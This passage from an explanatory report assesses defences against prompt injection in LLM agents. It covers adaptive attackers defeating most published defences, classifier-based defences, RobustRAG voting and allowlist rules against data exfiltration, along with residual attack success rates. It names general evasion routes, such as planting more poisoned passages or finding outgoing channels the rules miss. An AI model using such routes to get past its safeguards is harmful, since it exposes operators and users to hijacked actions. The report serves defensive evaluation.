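Researchers usually test a new defence against attacks that existed before it, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In October 2025, researchers reported that attackers who adapted to each defence had defeated most of the published defences they examined, including some that had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. Xiang and colleagues had warned that stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned claims of robustness in AI security more generally.

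Few of the results in this section meet that standard. Guo and Wei did use adapted attacks, which raised the success rate against their combined defences only from 4.3 to 5.4 percent. However, they leave testing against attackers who fully know the prompts to future work. Anthropic's attacker for the browser extension was adaptive in that it kept trying and combining known techniques. That is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but an easier one than an attacker who has spent weeks looking for text that the new classifier misses.

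The finding applies much less to RobustRAG's vote or to a program that blocks files from being sent to anyone outside a list. Their protection follows from arithmetic or fixed rules, so better wording does not help the attacker, who has to break an assumption by planting six passages instead of two or by finding an outgoing channel that the rules do not cover. Operators can check such assumptions in advance, but they cannot check how a classifier will respond to text that nobody has written yet.

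The falling rates are compatible with OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic also called the problem far from solved when it published the 1.4 percent figure, and said that even a 1 percent success rate is a meaningful risk. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that summarises public web pages, but the operator of an agent that can pay invoices might do better to use fixed rules as well as the classifier, despite the delays and lost tasks the rules cause.
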